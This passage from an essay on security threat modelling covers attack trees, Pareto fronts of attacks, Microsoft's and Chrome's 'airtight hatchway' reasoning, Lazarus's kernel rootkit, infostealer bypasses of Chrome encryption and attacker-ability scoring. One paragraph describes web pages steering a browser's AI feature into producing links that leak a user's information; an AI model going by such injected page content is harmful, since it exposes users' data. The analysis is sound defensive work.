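Attackers care about more than cost and damage. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists time, probability of success and required skill among the usual measures. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, apply dominance to any number of measures at once. They find it awkward to resolve conflicts between measures by converting everything into money, because analysts often grade skill only as low, medium or high.

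Adding a measure can make a dominated attack undominated. Suppose the cyberattack on the factory takes thirty days and forcing the door takes one. If time matters to the attacker, the cyberattack no longer dominates forcing the door, which joins the front. An undominated attack almost never becomes dominated this way. If neither of two attacks dominates the other, then unless they tie on every existing measure, each is better on at least one, and a new measure can't change that.

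Fila and Wideł give an example in which one way of stealing from a bank account dominates another on time and probability of success. A thief who tricks the victim into revealing login details, steals the victim's phone and transfers the money needs 125 units of time and succeeds with probability 0.114. Forcing the victim to reveal a PIN, stealing the card and withdrawing cash takes 135 units and succeeds with probability 0.057. But the first method requires a fake bank website, and a thief who couldn't build one might still choose the second. If the comparison included skill, the first method would no longer dominate the second.

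Dominance quickly becomes rarer as more measures are compared. If two attacks never tie and their rankings on different measures are unrelated, one always dominates the other when there is one measure, but only half the time with two, a quarter of the time with three, and one time in sixteen with five. Dominance is more common than this when attacks that are good on one measure tend to be good on the others. It is rarer when the measures conflict. Fila and Wideł observe, for example, that the cheapest attacks are often slow.

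They also construct a case in which no plan is dominated. In a version with 20 measures, the attacker makes ten choices, each between two different actions, and each of the 20 actions counts against the attacker on a different measure. All 1,024 resulting plans are on the front.

Uncertainty about success has a similar effect, because it makes backup plans useful. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga return to the factory example and give the cyberattack a 0.2 chance of success, the door 0.9 and the bomb 0.4. The door and bomb together then cause 117 damage on average. (The paper prints 112 because its sum swaps the damage from the door with the damage from the bomb.) Attempting all three steps costs 6 and causes about 143 damage on average, so this attack is now on the front, although it was dominated when every step was certain to work.

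In the panda network, the front grows to 31 attacks when the analysis includes the probability of success. All of them include an insider leaking location information, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga suggest that this is the most important attack to defend against. A defender can still use a long front to decide where to begin, but has little reason to ignore the other attacks on it.

The risk of detection is another measure that can change an attacker's choice. Buldas and colleagues combine it with the others by converting everything into money:

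expected profit = −cost + *p* × (gain − *s*) − (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *s* is the average penalty after a successful attack and *r* is the average penalty after a failed one. Both averages include the cases where nobody catches the attacker.

Their example is a software firm that fears a competitor will steal its code and release a product first. They based it on a real company but altered the numbers. Success would be worth $6 million to the competitor. Robbery is the most profitable way to steal the code, ahead of hiring a hacker or bribing a programmer. After including the cost of turning the code into a product, the whole plan has an expected profit of $319,000.

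The firm can buy one of two protection packages. One costs $1 million and doubles the chance of catching the robber, but the competitor's expected profit falls only to $219,000. The other costs $2 million and halves the chance that the robber gets in and obtains the code. The competitor would then expect to lose $896,000, so Buldas and colleagues recommend this package.

Measuring attacks only in money avoids long Pareto fronts, because any two attacks can be compared. But the analyst has to know how the attacker would weigh the risk of prison against money. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks, most notably terrorism, do not fit the model well.

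### What the defender can afford

The front for cost and damage leaves out what each defence costs. Copae and colleagues add this in their 2025 work on attack-defence trees. In their model, the defender chooses first, and the attacker sees the defences and takes the cheapest attack that still works. In their small example, one attack costs the attacker 5 and would cost the defender 4 to block. The other costs the attacker 10 and would cost the defender 8 to block.

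| Attacks blocked | Defender's cost | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Cheaper one | 4 | 10 |
| More expensive one | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | None |

Blocking only the more expensive attack is a dominated choice because the defender would do better to spend nothing. Blocking it becomes valuable once the defender can also afford to block the cheaper attack.

Copae and colleagues then analyse theft from a bank account. With no defences, the cheapest attack is at a cash machine and costs 90. If the defender spends 30 on covering the keypad, the thief turns to online banking, which costs 150. If the defender spends another 20 on security codes sent by text message, the thief returns to the cash machine with a hidden camera that defeats the keypad cover, which costs 165. Earlier work had reported only the 165 figure, which applies to a defender with unlimited money.

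This calculation counts the thief's phishing cost twice, once for the user name and once for the password, although a single fake website can collect both. When Copae and colleagues count it once, the cheapest attack with no defences is online and costs 80. Correcting this small mistake in the tree changes which defence a defender with little money should buy first. It is now the text-message codes, which cost 20 and leave the cash machine as the cheapest attack, at 90. With both defences, the cheapest attack costs 140.

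In the first calculation, a strong password is not part of any optimal defence, and Copae and colleagues suggest avoiding it. That advice depends on phishing remaining possible, and their tree contains no defence against it. If the bank found a way to stop phishing, thieves might go back to guessing passwords, and a strong password could become worth having.

### Guessed costs and missing attacks

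All these calculations need numbers that analysts seldom have. Buldas and colleagues say their figures are expert estimates, but argue that a rough range is often enough to identify the attacker's best option. This is reasonable when one option is much better than the others. In their example, stealing the code by robbery is worth about 580 times as much to the competitor as stealing it through a hacker.

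But that gap depends heavily on one guess, that there is a 0.6% chance the firm's computers have a bug the hacker can exploit. For a competitor who already knows of such a bug, the chance is 100%. The same formulas then give an expected profit of about $518,000 for the whole plan with a hacker in place of the robber, so the firm would still be worth attacking even if it spent $2 million on keeping robbers out.

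Better records help only partly. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) report that reliable values for every step are very difficult to obtain in practice. Data may cover only some steps, describe larger stages instead of individual steps, or contradict each other. Their method lets analysts enter figures at any level of the attack tree and add other known relations between steps.

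*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) replaces exact values with fuzzy numbers, which record how well each value in a range fits what the analyst knows. The result therefore shows the uncertainty. If the ranges for two attacks overlap, the analyst may be unable to tell whether one dominates the other.

An attack that nobody thought of is a harder problem. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, gives the example of pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and then hitting it with a hammer. An analyst who asks how to open the safe without the combination might not think of this. Nobody knows how many branches an attack tree should have, so nobody can be sure it is finished.

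A dominated attack stays dominated when a new attack is discovered, because the better option is still available. But discovering a new step can make a previously dismissed step valuable. If the factory's analyst had forgotten the bomb, blocking the door would have seemed to prevent at most $10,000 of damage, when it can actually prevent $110,000.

Researchers are trying to make attack trees more complete by automating the work. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses language models to draft the trees, though experts had not yet assessed them when the paper appeared. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) derives trees from a mathematical analysis of software, whereas Schneier relied on people to think of attacks. This method can find routes that people overlook, but only within the system the analyst has described, so it would miss the liquid nitrogen attack if the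 analyst described only the safe's electronic lock.

Shostack advises analysts to mark the branches they rule out instead of deleting them, so others can see that someone considered those attacks. He adds that they might test whether a branch marked as impossible really is.

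## Attacks that give the attacker nothing new: Windows and Chrome

A defender building an attack tree must estimate what each kind of attacker can do and what every step costs. The defender can skip nearly all of this work when an attack requires a power that already gives the attacker everything the attack would achieve.

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, collects reports of such attacks on his blog. He files them under "It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway", a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The character who says it is stuck in an airlock and has thought of an escape that only works from the other side of the door.

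In a February 2010 post, Chen imagines a bug in a driver, a program that runs inside the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls everything else on the machine. An attacker could exploit the bug by calling one of the driver's functions with strange values, but Windows lets only administrators call that function. Chen agrees that the bug needs fixing but denies that it is a security bug, because an administrator who wants to do damage already controls the machine and has no reason to use such a complicated method.

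The same reasoning applies to attackers with less power than an administrator. In 2024, Chen described a report that an attacker could take over a program by changing one value in its memory. To demonstrate this, the finder first obtained full control of the program, explaining that this step only stood in for some other flaw that would let an attacker write anywhere in the program's memory. Chen replied that the other flaw would then be the real vulnerability, and that an attacker who had it could take over the program in many ways without using the component in the report.

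A reader, Simon Farnsworth, described the general pattern in a comment on that post. An attacker has permission to do something that a component cannot do unless someone with the same permission modifies it. The attacker modifies the component, then reports a flaw in it.

Anyone who can cause the failure already has the permission, so Reach holds by definition for both present and future attackers. Persistence is almost as safe to assume, because administrators keep their powers until Microsoft redesigns Windows.

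Finders sometimes object that the access an attack requires is easy to get. A report to Microsoft described an attack that required placing a malicious file in a system folder that only administrators can write to. The finder argued that nearly all malware gains administrator rights as one of its first steps. Chen answered that the attack still gave administrator rights only to someone who already had them. One commenter compared the finder's argument to criticising a bank for leaving money lying around inside its vault, since nearly all bank robbers start by getting into the vault. If the finder is right about malware, Microsoft has a reason to make administrator rights harder to obtain, but not to add defences that an administrator could switch off.

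A very similar report can be correct when the folder is different. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, a post by Microsoft's Edge security team, describes a case in which Edge temporarily kept an installer in the user's Downloads folder. A website can get a browser to save a file there, so an attacker might have been able to run malicious code without first controlling anything on the machine. Putting a file in the Downloads folder takes much less power than running programs, so Reach failed.

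Even when Reach holds by definition, Choice and Preference can fail. A program with administrator rights might trigger Chen's driver bug by accident, which is a good reason to fix it. An administrator who could get the same result directly might still have a reason to prefer the more complicated method.

### What Microsoft promises to defend

Microsoft's criteria for issuing Windows security updates incorporate this reasoning. The company considers whether a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. If both are true, it intends to fix the flaw with an update or issue guidance. Otherwise, it considers a fix for the next version of Windows, though it allows exceptions.

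A security boundary is a separation between levels of trust that a software maker commits to defending. Microsoft names ten for Windows. For example, one user must not be able to read another's data without authorisation, and a program without administrator rights must not be able to tamper with the kernel. By default, anything Microsoft does not name is not a security boundary.

The criteria also list components that people often mistake for boundaries, including the separation between an administrator and the kernel. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that its security depends on. Administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates, so isolating the kernel from them would be ineffective.

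Microsoft treats another group of protections as defence in depth, features that make attacks harder but have known limits. One loads programs at unpredictable locations in memory so that an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. Microsoft doesn't promise to fix bypasses of these features, although it pays rewards for reports about some of them. It reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also exploit a flaw in a security boundary or trick the user.

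This reason is weaker than Chen's. His administrator gains nothing from the bug, but an attacker may need the bypass to complete an attack, just as the factory's attacker had to force the door before placing the bomb. In a 2024 reply to a reader, Chen described such features as secondary defences that reduce the impact of a vulnerability while developers still fix the vulnerability itself.

One exclusion can also lead to another. Shielded virtual machines are meant to protect a customer's secrets from a malicious host administrator, which works only if that administrator cannot compromise the kernel. Microsoft doesn't promise to prevent administrators from compromising the kernel, so it doesn't promise to fix flaws in shielded virtual machines either.

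In October 2024, Microsoft added boundaries that hold even against the ordinary kernel. Windows can use the processor's virtualisation hardware to run a separate Secure Kernel alongside the ordinary one. Microsoft now commits to defending the separation between the two, as well as small protected programs whose private data the Secure Kernel can read and the ordinary kernel cannot. Its exception for administrators applies only to the ordinary kernel, so an administrator who broke into one of these programs would gain something new. What an administrator already has "by definition" therefore depends on how Microsoft designs Windows, and a redesign can make a previously worthless attack useful.

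### Why Lazarus took the harder route

Chen asked why an administrator would bother to attack the kernel in a complicated way. Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea, has since shown one reason. Jan Vojtěšek's *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* describes an attack by the group that the security company Avast discovered. Lazarus already had administrator rights on its victims' machines and wanted access to the kernel, where an intruder can disrupt security software and hide its files and network traffic.

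Vojtěšek distinguishes three ways for an administrator to get there:

| Route into the kernel | Difficulty | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Install a driver with a publicly known flaw | Low | Low |
| Install another company's driver with a flaw that only the attacker knows | Medium | Medium |
| Use an unknown flaw in a driver already on the machine | High | High |

Earlier versions of the same Lazarus tool exploited publicly known flaws. This version exploited an unknown flaw in a driver that comes with Windows. Such flaws are harder to find, because there are fewer of these drivers and their code is usually better. They also become useless once Microsoft issues a fix, whereas an attacker can keep installing an old version of another company's driver after that company has fixed it.

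Vojtěšek says he can only speculate about the motive, but he believes it was mainly stealth. When attackers install a flawed driver, defenders can notice the file or notice Windows loading it. Lazarus is so notorious that it would have to replace any method someone exposed, and a stealthier one might last longer.

Reach held in this case, since Lazarus could take the easier route and had done so before. The argument failed at Preference because the known flaw, though easier to exploit, is less stealthy and so isn't the better option on every measure.

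Whether an attacker prefers an easy route or a harder one can depend on how closely defenders watch the easy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that undetected access to the kernel is worth 100 to an attacker and detected access is worth nothing. Using a known flaw costs 5, and finding an unknown one in Windows costs 30.

| Victim's network | Payoff from the known flaw | Payoff from the unknown flaw |
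|---|---|---|
| Poorly watched | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 | 0.95 × 100 − 30 = 65 |
| Closely watched | 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 | 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 |

Chen's prediction is correct for poorly watched networks but wrong for closely watched ones, so victims with good defences have the most reason to care about attacks that look needlessly complicated.

Avast reported the flaw in August 2023, and Microsoft fixed it in February 2024. Vojtěšek thinks the flaw may have only barely met Microsoft's criteria, but that Microsoft was right to fix it. After the fix, Lazarus would have to spend significant resources finding another such flaw or go back to noisier methods. The fix was valuable even though the group had other methods, because defenders are more likely to catch those.

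The fix does not clearly show that Microsoft made an exception to its rule. Attackers could also exploit the flaw from a type of Windows service account with fewer privileges than an administrator, so it may have met the ordinary criteria. Lazarus's choice is better evidence against the hatchway argument, because the group already had elevated privileges when it used the flaw.

Vojtěšek does not want Microsoft to declare the separation between administrators and the kernel a boundary yet. Attackers can still install flawed drivers, so the declaration would give users a false sense of security. But he approves of Microsoft's work to make the kernel harder to reach, which continues even though the company does not promise to maintain the separation. Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* announces that from October 2026 the company will gradually switch on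 a feature that allows only trusted code to run in the kernel, except on devices where someone has explicitly disabled it.

### Administrator protection

The hatchway argument applies once the attacker is an administrator, so its strength depends largely on how hard it is to become one. Many people use Windows from an account with administrator rights. A feature called User Account Control prompts them for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, but Microsoft treats it only as defence in depth.

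Microsoft designed a replacement, administrator protection, which withholds administrator rights from users until they need them. When a task requires those rights, Windows asks the user to confirm their identity and runs the task under a hidden, separate account. Windows removes the rights when the task ends. In May 2025, Microsoft told developers that this separation would be a new security boundary. In the feature's documentation, *Administrator protection*, Microsoft still described it that way in April 2026 and promised support for fixing any reported security bugs.

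The feature arrived later than Microsoft had planned. Microsoft's *October 28, 2025—KB5067036* (2025), the notes for a preview update, originally listed it, but the company postponed it in November. Petri's *Researchers Disclose Design Flaws in Windows 11 Administrator Protection* reports that James Forshaw had examined it at Microsoft's request. Forshaw works for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. In the team's *Bypassing Windows Administrator Protection* (January 2026), he wrote that he had found nine separate ways around the feature in preview versions of Windows. In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of vulnerabilities, described another way around it, with a severity rating of "high".

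Microsoft began releasing administrator protection to users on August 27, 2026, with the feature off by default. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026) describes it as "not classified as a formal security boundary", though it makes attacks harder. Microsoft included the August changes in its regular security update on September 8, according to its *The September 2026 Windows security update is now available* (2026).

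The August notes give no reason for the new classification. The reason cannot be that a bypass gives the attacker nothing, because malware that gets from a user's everyday rights to full administrator rights gains a great deal, whatever Microsoft calls the separation between them. Reading "not a security boundary" as "no benefit to the attacker" is therefore wrong for this feature, although it would be right for Chen's driver bug.

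### Chrome's saved passwords

A longer dispute over the same kind of argument involves Google's Chrome browser. In the summer of 2013, the software developer Elliott Kember complained in *Chrome’s insane password security strategy* that anyone sitting at a computer could open Chrome's settings and read the owner's saved passwords. Chrome revealed each password after one click on "show", without first asking for a master password. Kember had noticed this after Chrome made him import his passwords along with his bookmarks from Safari, Apple's browser.

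He called the usual technical replies valid, but complained that Google advertised Chrome to the general public, who didn't expect this. He suggested borrowing a computer from somebody non-technical, showing them a few of their own passwords and seeing how they reacted.

Schwartz (2013), in *Chrome Security Shocker Creates Password Anxiety*, reported the reply from Justin Schuh, the head of Chrome security. Schuh said anyone with access to a system could trivially recover the passwords any application had stored on it. He said a master password would be "security theater" and would make users less safe by giving them a false sense of security and encouraging dangerous behaviour.

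Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, sided with Kember and summed up the problem as how to get all your big sister's passwords. A younger brother with a minute at her keyboard can click "show", but he may not know how to extract a password that the browser hides. In his reply, Schuh treats everyone who reaches the keyboard as equally capable, which leaves out intermediate attackers like the brother.

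The gap in ability was fairly small. Schwartz notes that free programs could retrieve the passwords stored by Internet Explorer, and that skilled people could get those stored in Firefox and Opera even when the owner had set a master password. But the brother would need to find such a program, run it and finish before his sister came back. Someone who clicks a button out of curiosity might not do all that.

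Schuh's warning about false security is a separate argument, because a false sense of security could do harm even if the defence stopped some people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would read somebody's saved passwords if a click were enough, and that a master password would stop 95 of them. If the master password also made owners careless, the harm done by the other 5 would have to grow twentyfold before the owners were worse off overall. Schuh said that Google had years of evaluation and "quite a bit of data" behind its position, but his reported reply gave no figures for this effect.

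### Making theft cost more and show up more

In July 2024, Google added a defence to Chrome against attackers who were already running programs in the user's Windows account. These attackers use infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and cookies. Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, and some of them keep a user logged in. A thief who copies one of these session cookies can enter the user's account on that website without a password.

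Chrome on Windows had relied on the operating system's built-in encryption to protect stored data. Google explained that this protected the data from other users of the machine but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user. The new defence, app-bound encryption, uses a service with system privileges to check which program is requesting the data, and decryption fails if that program is not Chrome. Google began with cookies and planned to extend the protection to passwords and payment details.

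Google acknowledged that malware could still succeed by gaining system privileges or by inserting code into Chrome. It argued that legitimate programs shouldn't insert code into Chrome, so antivirus software would be more likely to notice. Google wanted to make theft harder and "far noisier". It was relying on the trade-off Lazarus had faced, in which the attacker has to give up either ease or stealth.

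Infostealer developers adapted within about two months. BleepingComputer reported in September 2024 that the makers of several infostealers claimed to have bypassed the new encryption. Researchers confirmed this for two of them, Lumma and Vidar. The developers of another product said they had worked out the encryption in ten minutes. Google responded that it had expected attackers to move to more observable techniques and was now seeing them do so.

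Raising attackers' costs seems to have been the weaker of the plan's two parts, because a developer can solve the problem once and sell the solution to every customer. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* describes repeated rounds of fixes and new bypasses. The most recent product it covers appeared in March 2026. Its developers rent it to other criminals, who therefore don't need the skill to build their own.

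It is harder to tell how much easier the thefts became to detect. Lumma's developers advertised that their new method needed no administrator rights and reduced the chances of detection. Malware sellers have reason to exaggerate, and the researchers' tests showed that the theft worked but did not establish that it was hard to detect. Still, the advertisement suggests that customers cared about detection. Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* judges that the encryption "raised the bar", even though many infostealers have since adapted. Kaspersky is more pessimistic and thinks infostealer developers find new methods faster than browser makers can respond.

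### Cookies that work on only one machine

In its next defence, Google accepts much of what Schuh said in 2013. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably stop sophisticated malware from taking cookies on any operating system. Their method instead makes stolen cookies useless.

When a user logs in, a security chip in the computer creates a secret key that cannot leave the machine. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it still has access to the key to get a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer cannot give this proof, so the cookie soon stops working. Ackerman and colleagues report that session theft fell significantly among the sessions Google protected this way, but they give no figure.

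This defence shows why the claim that an attacker inside the account has already won is incomplete. Malware can act as the user only while it stays on the machine, but an ordinary session cookie, once stolen, can work from another computer after the owner has removed the malware. Ackerman and colleagues note that criminals also bundle, trade and sell this access. A stolen cookie is therefore more useful to a thief in some ways than control of the machine. Tying the cookie to the machine removes that advantage even if malware gets in.

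Google made the method publicly available to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026. By the end of May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) had announced that the method was on by default for business customers, who cannot turn it off, and available to people with personal Google accounts.

The protection does not yet cover everyone. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Scott Helme found in the summer of 2026 that Google was still introducing it gradually on Apple computers. His own computer was in a comparison group, for which Google had switched off a necessary component. Each website also has to add support, and Report URI, where Helme works on this, was offering the protection to 10% of its users. The session continues with an ordinary cookie if the browser does not support the protection or, according to The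 Hacker News' *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), if the device has no secure storage for the key. Thieves can still steal usable cookies from all these people, so the older defences still matter.

### Attackers with only some of the powers

Unlike Berners-Lee's younger brother, who has the account owner's full access but little skill, other attackers may be highly skilled but have only part of that access. *User Profiles* (Somé, Durumeric and colleagues, 2025) examines what such attackers could do with a browser profile, the folder where a browser keeps cookies, passwords, extensions, website permissions and other settings.

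They distinguish attackers who can only read the folder, attackers who can also write to it, and attackers who can also run existing commands on the machine. They consider all three weaker than malware, which can usually make arbitrary changes to the system. These weaker attackers are realistic. On many shared Linux computers, one user can read another's files by default. A flawed program that unpacks compressed files may let an attacker write to folders the user never chose.

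The table gives some of their results for Firefox and for browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge:

| Attack | Firefox, read only | Chromium, read only | Either, read and write |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the browsing history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take over a logged-in session | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steal saved passwords | No | No | Yes |
| Install a malicious extension | No | No | Yes |
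| Change permissions for devices such as the camera | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows the value of an imperfect defence. Chromium encrypts cookies and Firefox does not. An attacker who can write to the folder can get around the encryption, but one who can only read the folder cannot take over a Chromium session. A designer who considered only malware would see no difference between the two browsers here.

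An attacker may not need a program on the victim's machine. Chromium browsers let a website read and change files on a user's computer if the user selects the files and grants permission. The browser blocks certain sensitive folders, including its own profile, but Somé and colleagues found shortcomings in these protections and showed that a website could exploit them to compromise browser profiles.

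That website has only some of the powers the hatchway argument assumes. It can change the files it has permission for, but it cannot replace the browser or run arbitrary programs. Through the profile, it can turn access to one folder into control over the user's browsing. That control is new to the website, so the hatchway argument is no reason to ignore the attack.

Somé and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to trick the user into granting access, which makes the attack unsuitable against billions of people. They think attackers are more likely to use it against selected victims, such as celebrities with private photographs in an online account.

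Their paper also gives a reason to doubt the argument as it applies to full malware. Browser makers have traditionally replied that malware could do something more powerful, such as altering the browser. Somé and colleagues cite several malware packages that had complete control of their victims' machines and still went after saved passwords, cookies or whole profiles. They suggest that attackers often want money and that web technologies are a convenient way to get it, so a more powerful option is not a better one for a thief who only wants to get into a bank account.

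### What Chrome still leaves out

A June 2026 version of Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* still places attacks from within the user's account outside Chrome's threat model. Someone who has logged in as the user, or can run software with the user's privileges, can change programs and settings and read all the user's data. The developers conclude that nothing Chrome can do would provide "a serious guarantee of defense". They treat infected machines the same way, because malware running as the user can do anything the user can.

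Somé and colleagues call the browser makers' attitude contradictory, since Google excludes these attackers from its threat model but also builds defences against them. The two positions are compatible if the threat model lists only what Google guarantees. Google never offered a guarantee with app-bound encryption, and justified it by the trouble it would cause thieves. But if the threat model is only a list of guarantees, users can't infer from the exclusion whether such attacks are common or harmful, or whether a partial defence would be worthwhile.

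The developers give a different reason for excluding gaps in the list of folders that websites cannot open. They say the list is a second line of defence against users granting access by accident, and a website gets nothing unless the user explicitly selects a file or folder. This reason relies on the user's consent, not on the attacker having a better option. It is convincing when users understand what they are sharing, but someone who gives a folder to a website that promises to organise their files may not know that the folder contains their browser profile.

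Other browser makers gave Somé and colleagues mixed replies. Several described ways to protect profiles, and Firefox's security team was keen to consider these attackers. Others answered that securing files was the operating system's job. Protection also makes profiles harder to move between computers, which people like to do. Google warned companies that app-bound encryption would not work for profiles moved this way.

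Chrome's developers also apply the hatchway argument to the browser's AI features. A web page may be able to make such a feature produce a link that leaks information when the user follows it. The developers don't count this as a new danger, partly because web pages can already supply links. This reasoning is correct if the AI feature has access only to information the page already has. But if the feature also has access to the user's other tabs or e-mail, its link could carry information that the page couldn't have put in a link itself. The developers do accept reports of pages that cause an AI feature to take unintended actions or leak information.

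Some exclusions depend more on what the defender can do than on what the attacker would prefer. Microsoft's Edge team describes its encryption of stored passwords as a deterrent and excludes attacks on it only until the team has stronger protections in place. Chrome's developers generally don't treat it as a security bug when an employee gets around an employer's browser settings. They make an exception for ChromeOS, Google's own operating system, where Chrome works more closely with the rest of the system and can offer stronger guarantees. The employee gains as much by getting around the settings on ChromeOS as on other systems.

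## Attackers of middling ability

Microsoft can ignore an attack that only administrators can carry out, because every administrator already has a better option. In other cases, the better option often takes more skill, money or access than the attack being dismissed, and some attackers can carry out only the dismissed attack.

For now, we can treat ability as a single number, although real attackers, and AI systems especially, can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Causing the failure requires ability *a*, and the better option requires a higher ability *b*. An agent below *a* can do neither. An agent at *b* or above can do both and, if Preference holds, takes the better option. The intermediate range runs from *a* up to, but not including, *b*. An agent in this range can cause the failure but can't take the better option, so it will cause the failure whenever that beats doing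 nothing.

Take 100 attackers, of whom 60 can do nothing, 30 can cause only the failure and 10 can also take the better option:

| Attackers | Number | Best choice | Harm from each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 30 | The failure | 10 | 300 |
| Strong | 10 | The better option | 50 | 500 |

The failure accounts for 300 of the 800 units of harm. An analyst who considers only capable adversaries will miss all 300, because no capable adversary would use the failure.

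Blocking the failure prevents those 300 units if the middling attackers have no other route. Blocking the better option prevents 400, because the 10 strong attackers fall back on the failure and do 10 units each. A defender who can take only one measure should therefore still block the better option.

The size of the intermediate range depends on how quickly the number of capable people falls as difficulty rises. If each step up in difficulty halves that number, half the people who can cause the failure cannot carry out a better option that is one step harder. Three quarters cannot carry out one that is two steps harder, as in the table, and seven eighths cannot carry out one that is three steps harder.

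Attackers can also move between the rows. If a new tool lets 20 of the weak attackers cause the failure, harm rises by 200. If a different tool makes the better option as easy as the failure, the intermediate range is empty and the dominance argument becomes valid, but total harm rises to 2,000 because 40 attackers now do 50 units of harm each. An attacker might also pay for training to gain the better option. If the failure is worth 10 to a middling attacker and the better option is worth 50, the training is worth buying for less than 40. Above that price, the attacker does better to skip the training and cause the failure.

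### Scoring what an attack demands

Security evaluators have a way of ranking attackers that keeps the middle in view. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing the security of computer products, scores each attack by its "attack potential", the effort an attacker needs to find the weakness and exploit it. Evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | No points | Most points |
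|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less | 19, for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman | 8, for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 11, for details that only a few people know |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access | 10, for a month's access or a hundred samples |
| Equipment | Standard | 9, for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything more is Beyond High. A high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. An expert with specialised equipment who needs a day scores 10 points, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. A layman with standard equipment who needs three months also scores 10.

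The maker declares which band of attackers its product resists, and the product fails if any attack in that band or a lower one succeeds. If the maker claims resistance to Moderate attackers, a successful 12-point attack counts against the product, even if someone capable of an 18-point attack would do something else. Evaluators therefore never have to predict what the strongest attacker would prefer.

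Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal that users unlock with a code of four to six digits. The rules allow 5,026 four-digit codes, and the terminal limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a four-digit code takes about 42 hours on average. The attack requires patience but no expertise or special equipment, and it scores 1 point. A national intelligence service would probably have a quicker way in, but a designer who ignored the guessing attack for that reason would leave the terminal open to anyone with enough time to guess the code.

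The standard leaves motivation out of the points table because motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack. According to the standard, a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise, while an expert with little motivation may not attack.

A published tool can lower a score abruptly. According to the standard, attackers with little expertise are usually limited in the equipment they can use, unless other people create easy-to-use attack tools and distribute them freely. An attack that takes an expert two months with specialised equipment scores 6 + 7 + 4 = 17. If somebody then releases a program that lets a layman do it in a day on an ordinary computer, the score falls to 0. Evaluators who combine a certified product with another one have to reconsider the certified product's publicly known weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

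The version for smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), gives one score for finding an attack and another for carrying it out, then adds them. The total covers both steps, so it overstates the difficulty for someone who downloads a finished script and only has to run it.

FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from a Swedish certification body, requires evaluators to report a remaining weakness only if an attacker one band above the level tested could exploit it. The reason given is that evaluators typically won't recognise the harder ones. A buyer of a product tested against Basic attackers therefore can't conclude from the report that a Moderate attacker would find nothing.

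### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, grades potential thieves of AI models by "operational capacity". A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who copies them has the model. The five levels are amateurs; professional opportunists; crime syndicates and insiders; standard operations by leading cyber institutions; and top-priority operations by the best of those institutions.

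According to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. A defender needs this information to check Reach. If a crime syndicate could carry out one attack but not the supposedly better one, it is in the intermediate range for that pair, regardless of what a state could do.

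The report also defines five levels of security, so a company that doesn't expect to stop the best state agencies could still aim for a level that stops criminals. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extends the scheme from weights to the know-how behind AI progress, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It lists 44 attack methods in nine categories and matches five new security levels to five levels of attacker. The framework, which RAND calls descriptive rather than prescriptive, sets out what protection a given secret would need against a given attacker and leaves the company to decide which attackers to defend against.

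### Mossad or not-Mossad

Mickens (2014), a Microsoft researcher, makes fun of such distinctions in his humorous column *This World of Ours*. He writes that in the real world "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. He says that nothing will help against Mossad, but that a good password and not answering dubious e-mail will probably be enough against anyone else.

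Mickens's joke contains a serious argument. If a password already stops the weak attackers and nothing stops the strong ones, any further defence is useful only against attackers in between. Mickens suggests that there are too few of these to matter, and that researchers should work on helping ordinary people choose passwords. For example, he mocks research on hijacking pacemakers by radio, an attack he says threatens only the 0.002% of people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists. The figure is a joke, but if such victims really are that rare, the reasoning is sound whether or not the hobbyist has a better option.

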